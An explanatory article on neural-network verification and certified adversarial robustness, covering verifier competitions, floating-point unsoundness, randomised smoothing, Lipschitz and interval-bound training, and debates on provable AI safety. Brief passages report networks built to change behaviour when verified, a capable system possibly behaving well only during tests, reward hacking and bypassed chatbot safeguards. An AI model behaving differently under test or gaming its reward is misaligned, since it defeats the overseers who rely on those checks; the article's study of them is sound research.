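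Two equally robust networks can differ greatly in how hard they are to certify. The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they have more unstable ReLUs but give the same output for every input. In 2026, the two best tools still proved all 96 of the benchmark's true properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 28. Because equally robust networks can differ in this way, some developers include the bounds themselves in training.

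### When verifiers disagree

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. But a verdict of "safe" usually comes with no evidence that another program could check, so users have to trust the verifier, a complicated program that may have bugs.

The 2026 competition recorded 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Agate, a new tool, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The organisers detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some may have been missed.

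On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "safe" for all 200 tasks and took first place, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, compared with 127 for the winner, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 tasks, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done as well as ACT. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they had removed most of the images with known errors.

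Two other benchmarks test the verifiers directly. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks much as in Katz and colleagues' proof. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it, although its method is sound in theory. The other contains hidden counterexamples that PGD rarely finds. On its 60 tasks, α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and PyRAT found seven, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

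Some tools can return "safe" without a strict proof. SobolBox samples many inputs and returns "safe" when the sampled outputs stay within the limits, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV can use a statistical method on larger networks, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition awards these answers the same points as strict proofs. Its organisers hope to eventually require every "safe" verdict to include a proof that a separate program can check.

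### From exact numbers to the running program

Most proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven digits in the common 32-bit format. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000.

Suppose somebody adds this sum to the margin of the worked network:

$$(10^8+1)-10^8-1$$

In exact arithmetic it is zero, so the proof that the margin is at least 0.4 for $\varepsilon=0.3$ remains valid. A 32-bit program that works from left to right gets −1, so the lowest margin it computes is −0.6. A program that subtracts $10^8$ from $10^8$ first gets zero, and so does a 64-bit program.

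Only a dishonest developer would add such a sum, but ordinary networks also produce many smaller rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny, so the proofs most at risk are those where the lowest margin is barely above zero.

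A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it does this for the sum above, using 32-bit arithmetic and the same order, it gets a range from −1 to 7, which includes the wrong result. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic gets a range of exactly zero and misses that result.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) generalised this point in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A bound on the exact output doesn't necessarily bound the deployed program's output, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the operations. On a GPU, the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They argue that properly accounting for the deployed program's arithmetic would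 take far more computation than verifying the network in exact arithmetic.

Ladner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in judging the competition. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for refuting it. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't count against a tool that found a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the program that runs the network.

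PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound. In 2026 they limited that claim to CPUs, although they entered the tool on a machine with a GPU.

Aviation has stricter rules for conventional software. Urban and Miné explain that its certification standard doesn't accept a proof about source code as covering the compiled program unless the compilation is also certified. Some manufacturers use or are considering a compiler that has been proven correct. Neural networks go through similar translations after training, such as when a developer rounds the weights to fewer digits to make a network faster. A proof completed before that step applies to a different program from the one in use.

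## Can training be designed so that a guarantee comes with it?

A verifier often runs out of time on a network trained only for accuracy or for resistance to attacks. Developers can instead choose a proof method first, then train or combine networks so that the method succeeds on as many inputs as possible. Regularisation, curriculum learning and ensembles can each help by raising a quantity that a theorem converts into a guarantee, though none of them provides a guarantee alone.

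### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a probabilistic certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the class that wins most often. If the winning class has a share of at least $p>\tfrac12$ over all possible noise, no change shorter than the following ℓ2 radius can alter the answer:

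$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof asks how quickly an attacker can take votes away. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share of $p$, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. That boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input, so the share after the move is at least

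$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to 91%, and a move of 1 can lower it to 63%. A move of 1.16 can lower it to 50%, where the vote may flip. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

An ordinary majority vote among models has no such limit. However, the theorem doesn't ensure that $p$ is large. Ordinary networks do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. That training guarantees nothing by itself, but it raises $p$, which gives a larger radius.

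### The price of a smoothed answer

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the procedure counts votes on $n$ copies and uses a lower confidence bound. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. At 99.9% confidence the bound is then $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives these radii for $\sigma=0.5$:

| Copies, all voting alike | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
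| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object that randomised smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs to certify one image, so most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. They also consider its error rate of up to 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical. The first objection is stronger, because for a unanimous vote, lowering the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many noisy copies of the image for the same radius.

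Smoothing is much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel. Changing each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ produces a change of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers all changes of up to about 0.8/255 per value, whereas the usual ImageNet test allows 4/255. Covering 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. With $p=0.99$, that requires $\sigma=2.6$ on values between 0 and 1, which is enough noise to obscure most of the image.

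Another kind of noise doesn't solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for a broad family of noise distributions. However, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information.

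### Adding more base models

Because the theorem holds for any base classifier, a developer can replace the single network with the average of several. The radius grows only if the average is right on more of the noisy copies. Suppose one network's margin across these copies is roughly normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The network is then right on a share $\Phi(m/s)$ of them, and the radius is $\sigma m/s$. Averaging $M$ such networks, whose margins have a correlation of $c$, keeps the mean and reduces the spread, so the radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt{M/(1+(M-1)c)}$, as the distance did for an ensemble of linear models. But networks trained on the same images tend to misclassify the same noisy copies. With $c=0.8$, ten networks enlarge the radius by 10% for ten times the computation, and adding more could never enlarge it by more than 12% in total. Horváth, Müller and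 colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, based their ensembles on this reduction in spread and found the largest gains for inputs close to a boundary between classes.

### Networks whose slope has a proven limit

Suppose that a network's scores, taken together, never move by more than $L$ times the ℓ2 distance the input moves. The margin between two classes then moves by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times that distance, so the answer is safe within

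$$R=\frac{\min_{k\ne y}(z_y-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

This resembles Jakubovitz and Giryes's estimate for their Jacobian penalty, but it is a proof because $L$ holds everywhere. An image with a margin of 1.4 in a network with $L=1$ has a certified radius of 0.99. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that the certificate takes only one run of the network.

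Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the margin and $L$ by ten, so the radius stays the same. The scale still matters during training, so *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature, a constant that divides the scores in the loss, as part of the Lipschitz constant. For example, with two classes and $L=1$, an image with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and training can still reduce that loss by moving the boundary further away. With $L=10$, the same image at the same distance from the boundary can have a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.00005, so widening the radius would barely reduce the loss.

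A good $L$ is hard to find. *LiST* notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but it may be very loose. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4, although the pair returns its input unchanged. Ten such pairs have a true constant of 1 but a bound of about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

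One solution is a penalty on the bound itself. LiResNet, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind LipNeXt, estimates each block's constant during training and adds the product to the loss. This is regularisation of the kind that developers have long used, except that it lowers the number that appears in the certificate. (The usual way of estimating the constants approaches them from below, so the final certificate needs a careful calculation.)

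The other solution is to build layers for which the product is exact. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its constant is 1, and so is the product of any number of them. LipNeXt follows this approach:

1. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, so the result is still orthogonal.
2. To save computation, the optimiser approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series. The small errors add up, so once per epoch it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.
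3. Instead of convolutions, the network moves some channels of the image by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, with or without a change of sign.
4. The network takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the others unchanged. A ReLU would turn negative values into zero and so lose part of the signal.

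With 256 million parameters, LipNeXt classified 85.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by only 0.65/255. A network with a quarter as many parameters had a lower clean accuracy, 81.5%, but certified more images at the larger radius of 108/255, 45.9% against 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which therefore also affects networks with certificates. Training on extra synthetic images reversed the pattern. With those images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

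These networks have been weakest on ImageNet. LipNeXt, scaled up to two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Randomised smoothing had already certified 37% at that radius in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 tests on a sample of images, though its certificates have a small chance of error and need many runs for each image. In tests at the smaller radius of 36/255, LipNeXt classified 57.0% of clean images correctly, while adversarially trained networks on RobustBench reach 78.6%.

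Part of the loss comes from using one constant for the whole input space. A network that is nearly flat around a photograph but steep somewhere else gets a small radius for the photograph. The certificate also assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, so the warnings about rounding in verification apply here. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both work best for ℓ2 changes, though some Lipschitz designs target ℓ∞ changes. In SortNet, for example, every unit sorts its inputs and combines them with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so no score can move further than the largest change to any pixel.

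### Training on interval bounds

For ℓ∞ changes, the most common approach trains on the verifier's own bounds. Interval bound propagation gives a lowest possible margin for each wrong class, and the loss at those margins is at least as high as the true worst loss. An attack gives a loss that is at most as high:

$$L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L_{\text{interval}}$$

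In the two-input network used to explain verification, the true lowest margin at a radius of 0.3 was 0.4, and the interval bound was −0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.51 and 0.80. Adversarial training minimises the first loss, and certified training minimises the second. If the second is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every margin is positive and the image is certified.

Training on this loss at the full radius from the start tends to fail. Intervals widen with every layer, so an untrained deep network has a huge loss, and one easy way to lower it is to shrink the weights until the network ignores its input. The original method, which Gowal and colleagues published in 2019, therefore uses a schedule. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it, the radius rises from zero to its final value over up to hundreds of epochs.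 Meanwhile a weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 in the loss

$$\kappa\,L(x)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights and penalties that keep the intervals from growing too fast. The schedule is a curriculum, but the proof doesn't depend on it, because a verifier checks the finished network on each image.

The schedule can also depend on how many images the network is certified on. *BernBRS* (2026), a paper on networks built from Bernstein polynomials, starts training some of its classifiers at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch, the radius grows by a quarter if the network is certified on at least 80% of 2,000 images, and shrinks by a fifth otherwise. Reaching the target therefore takes at least 11 of the 40 epochs. Because the 2,000 images come from the test set, certified accuracy on them may overstate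 what the network would achieve on new images, though each certificate remains valid.

Kaulen and colleagues call tuning on the test set common practice in certified training, and they followed it in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the achievable combinations of clean and certified accuracy were strictly worse for every method.

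### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training only on interval bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a well-tuned network trained this way classifies about half of the clean images correctly. The training loss doesn't have to be a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a verifier will check the network afterwards. Newer methods therefore train on a value between the loss under attack and the interval bound.

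SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals over a small box near the worst point that an attack has found. In the two-input network, an attack at a radius of 0.3 ends at (0.2, 0.2). A box of radius 0.06 that touches this corner from the inside contains all inputs with both values between 0.2 and 0.32. Intervals over this box give a lowest margin of 0.28 and a loss of 0.56, much closer to the true 0.51 than the 0.80 for the full set. The small box could miss the real worst point in another network, so the loss proves nothing. MTL-IBP, from 2024, is simpler and adds the two losses with a weight $\alpha$:

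$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss in the same example is 0.54.

The latest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to produce internal features similar to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which instead trains the new network to assign the same probabilities to attacked images that the teacher assigns to the clean versions, and adds the interval loss with a small weight. Melis and colleagues varied this weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

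A method can be more accurate under attack yet certify fewer images. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist and AD-CERT with the same teacher on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255, CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but certified fewer images (59.80% against 65.20%). In De Palma's own tests, CC-Dist certified 64.43%, so the teacher and the settings make a large difference.

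Kaulen and colleagues show how large that difference can be across methods. They gave each of four methods 300 training runs with automatically chosen settings and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each achieved. At 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP, which mixes intervals with linear relaxation, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published result. At 8/255, all four methods, including the original interval training, reached about 35% certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues' version of interval training had already reached 34.97% in 2021, so progress at this radius has been very slow.

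### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Networks trained with interval bounds have usually been more accurate and easier to certify than those trained with linear relaxation, even though linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 work by Jovanović and colleagues that traced this paradox to the behaviour of the loss during training.

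CROWN's lower bound on a ReLU's output can jump when a weight changes slightly. A common rule uses the line $b$, where $b$ is the ReLU's input, when the input range extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise. For a range from −0.50 to 0.51, the rule chooses $b$, and the lower bound is −0.50. For a range from −0.51 to 0.50, it chooses 0, and the lower bound is 0. Gradient descent works badly on a loss with such jumps. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

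Training on intervals also makes the network easier to verify. Interval bounds become loose when a later layer undoes what an earlier layer did, as in the sum-and-difference layers whose bounds became 32 times too wide. A network can reach a low interval loss only if it mostly avoids such cancellation, and this also makes other verifiers faster. According to Melis and colleagues, Mao and colleagues confirmed that interval training tightens the bounds in this way and found that other methods don't. Avoiding cancellation also rules out many accurate networks, which is one reason clean accuracy falls.

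The paradox is therefore mainly a problem of optimisation. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and that researchers have begun to smooth the loss to make such training work. The success of methods like SABR, which apply intervals only where the bounds stay fairly tight, also suggests this.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same radius

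The table gives some of the best recent results for ℓ∞ changes, in per cent. The figures for AD-CERT and SortNet come from Melis and colleagues, those for MTL-IBP from Kaulen and colleagues, and those for CC-Dist and plain adversarial training from De Palma. For the adversarially trained networks, De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images. The last CIFAR-10 row shows the 2024 record holder on RobustBench.

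| Benchmark | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| | Adversarial, same small network | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| | SortNet | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |
| | Adversarial, same small network | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, record holder | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | – | 30.67 |
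| | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |
| | Adversarial, same small network | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |
| | Adversarial, same small network | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the record holder's accuracy under attack is 38 points higher than AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Only about one of those points comes from images that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to certify in AD-CERT's network. About five more are the gap between that network and an adversarially trained one of the same size. The other 32 are the gap between the small adversarially trained network and the record holder, which is far larger and was trained on many synthetic images.

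So most of the gap reflects scale and data, and it isn't known how much certified training could gain from them. LipNeXt gained six points from synthetic images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which is encouraging. Larger networks are also harder to verify unless their design provides a bound, as it does in Lipschitz networks. Even for the small networks at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR ones. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing their conclusions.

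The larger loss from certified training at 8/255 is in clean accuracy, which is 24 points lower than in the adversarially trained network of the same size. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have basic limits at this radius, since SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, certifies more images than any of them.

Certified training doesn't always give lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT kept 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 93.83% for its teacher. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that pure interval training beat adversarial training with 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at large radii, in experiments with shallower networks and longer training. A method that mixes single-step attacks with interval bounds also prevented catastrophic overfitting in their tests.

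### Does ambiguity in the labels cap certified accuracy?

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proposes a limit that no training method could pass. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have on a given distribution, and it is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. If 70% of a set of identical blurred photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, no classifier can be right on more than 70% of them.

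Requiring robustness raises this minimum. Suppose cats are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line and dogs between 10 and 20. A boundary at 10 makes no errors. If an attacker can move any input by up to 0.5, they can push inputs between 9.5 and 10.5 across the boundary, which is 5% of the total. Moving the boundary slightly only changes which 5% are vulnerable. Zhang and Sun extend this idea by spreading each input evenly over its perturbation set, which makes the classes overlap more, and then estimating the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. For CIFAR-10 they get a cap of 67.49% on certified accuracy, compared with a best result of 62.84% from 2023. That result comes from SABR at a radius of 2/255, so the cap appears to refer to the same radius.

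AD-CERT's 65.08% is below this cap, but attack results make the cap doubtful. A limit that comes from the data applies to every classifier, including those nobody can certify. The record holder classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If the cap were right, at least 600 of those 7,371 test images would have to be breakable at 2/255, although no attack has broken them even at 8/255. Attacks can miss errors, so this doesn't disprove the cap, but attacks newer than AutoAttack have hardly changed the scores of plain adversarially trained networks.

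The weak point is probably the estimate of how much the classes overlap, which has to be approximated because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests a much higher limit, near 90% at 8/255 and higher still at 2/255. Some overlap may well be unavoidable, but on this evidence it explains little of the gap between 35.84% and 73.71%.

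## Must guarantees come from verification?

Certified networks misclassify many more clean images than the best adversarially trained ones, so developers who want proofs must accept more ordinary mistakes. Researchers disagree about when this tradeoff is worthwhile. Some argue that proof is necessary where failures would be serious or an attacker is looking for them. Others reply that the available proofs address threats nobody faces, and that proofs can't cover systems that act in the open world. A middle group would accept measured failure rates, several layers of safeguards and a reasoned argument that the whole system is safe enough.

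### The case for proof

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, 2018) wanted to end the arms race in which each new defence is broken by a stronger attack. Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can favour models on which that attack works badly. Minimising an upper bound is safer because a loose bound overstates a model's worst-case loss, which steers training away from that model.

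"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" (Raghunathan et al., 2018) derived an upper bound on the loss that an attack of limited size could cause in a network with one hidden layer, and used that bound in training. On MNIST, the trained network had a clean error of 4.2%, and the bound guaranteed that no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. That is a weak result by later standards, but it holds for every attack within that limit, including those invented since.

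Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that any such proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. A verifier then determines whether the system has the property in that environment. For an image classifier, the environment can be the perturbation set and the property can be a positive margin. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they doubt that anyone can list all the variables that the environment model should contain. They treat verified AI as a goal and count modelling the environment and specifying the property among its five main challenges.

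Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A proof may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it, so people could demand proofs from an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware, so that chips run only code with a proof of compliance and DNA synthesis machines won't start without a proof of safety.

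Their plan mostly avoids verifying large neural networks, which they consider too messy. AI would discover useful algorithms, and the deployed version would be ordinary code with a proof attached. Tegmark gave a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from training. He also proposed banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, like the ban on selling drugs without them.

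Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned these ideas into a general framework. Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia are among its 17 authors. A guaranteed safe system needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

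Besides strict proofs, the framework accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and can accept an estimate that converges on the true probability with more computation. But Dalrymple and colleagues rank ordinary testing near the bottom of their scale of verifiers. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users bypassed its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

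### Knocking over the stop sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers fit the usual threat model. They distinguished attackers who must make a change nobody can notice, those who must only preserve the content, those who must only avoid looking suspicious, and those who can submit anything. They looked for a real product whose attackers needed an unnoticeable change and found no compelling example.

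Attackers often have simpler options than a subtle change to the input. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could calculate a subtle pattern of stickers, but they could also put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match will crop the picture or film a television screen to escape detection, since their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they aren't limited to small changes to an existing message.

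Certified accuracy also has a weakness as a measure of security, because it assumes that the attacker starts from an input drawn at random. An attacker who can choose the starting point, as a spammer can, needs only one input that the model gets wrong. A certificate for 65% of inputs doesn't stop him from using one of the other 35%.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend robustness to small perturbations as a minimal requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when pixels change imperceptibly is relying on something that has no meaning to a person, whether or not anyone attacks it. Certification methods also extend to other changes, such as rotation. A rotated image lies far from the original in pixel distance, but a verifier can treat the angle as the input and prove that the answer stays the same for every angle in a range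 such as −10 to 10 degrees.

They also argue that nobody can define "looks the same" in general, and that a second network would judge it unreliably, as with text. If so, a certificate for a crude set of inputs is better than one for a realistic set, because only the crude set can be defined.

Mangal and colleagues also prove that, apart from sampling error, certified accuracy carries over to attacked images from the same source if the true label never changes within the certified radius. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests that this assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255.

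A certificate can also work while the system is in use:

1. The system receives an image, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon$.
2. It tries to prove that its answer is the same everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the image it received.
3. If the proof succeeds, the system answers. The unaltered image lies within that distance, so the attacker hasn't changed the answer.
4. If the proof fails, the system abstains or asks a person.

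The attacker can still force the system to abstain, and the answer may have been wrong before the attack. But the check needs no list of known attacks, and it covers images that were not in any test set. The check has to be fast, so Mangal and colleagues favour networks trained for certification over proofs added after training.

This argument answers the objection that small perturbations don't matter, but it doesn't show that certificates would have stopped a real attack. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences. For a developer worried about the stop sign, Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument.

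### Failure rates, layers and safety cases

Engineers in other fields rarely prove that a whole system is safe. They make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The evidence may include proofs, tests, records of past failures and backup systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a positive safety case, and accept that it may combine theory and experiment. Their main disagreement with people who prefer mixed evidence is about how much experiments can establish on their own.

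The simplest experimental evidence is a count of failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is correct, but the confidence it supports is weak, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes three million miles without a failure.

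The rule also shows that testing alone is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The industry therefore combines tests with analysis, strict development procedures and redundant components.

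Redundancy, like an ensemble, helps only to the extent that its components fail on different cases. Layers of different kinds, such as a filter and a limit on what the system can do, should share fewer failures than two filters would.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similarly mixed position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and thinks a new field benefits from a portfolio of approaches, but he considers many papers about verification substantial over-claims. A portfolio is hard to argue against as a research strategy, but as an argument that a particular system is safe, it is only as good as the evidence that its parts fail independently.

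### A collision, and harm

How much a proof can achieve depends first on whether anyone can write down the property to be proved. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a favourable case. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. An expert can judge whether this rule is right, and a verifier can check it for every combination of the five numbers.

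Passengers care that the aircraft don't collide, and even this rule doesn't guarantee that. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined the networks together with a model of the aircraft's movements. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found situations that end in a collision. Proofs about each individual piece of advice can therefore be correct even when the sequence of advice leads to a collision.

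For this reason, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system. A rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state without referring to the car's neural networks or defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The environment model then becomes the difficult part, because the car relies on its sensors and networks to locate objects.

"Do no harm" is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways to make the rule precise for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If harm is judged by the advice's actual effects, the verifier needs a model of the recipient and much of the world around them. If harm is judged by what the chatbot believes to be harmful, somebody needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as blunt advice that upsets someone but helps them later.

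A measurable substitute tends to fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a rule against naming dangerous chemicals would block a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia, but permit a harmful recipe that uses brand names. Developers can also learn the specification from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data leave it ambiguous, however much is collected. For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer it slightly or strongly, and their choices would be the same either way. Learned reward models are also open to reward hacking.

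Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that these limits are theoretical as well as practical, partly because verifying the meaning of a system's own output is NP-complete for the system even in simplified forms. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet tools now check the ACAS Xu networks in seconds. The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a more serious obstacle, since faster computers wouldn't remove it.

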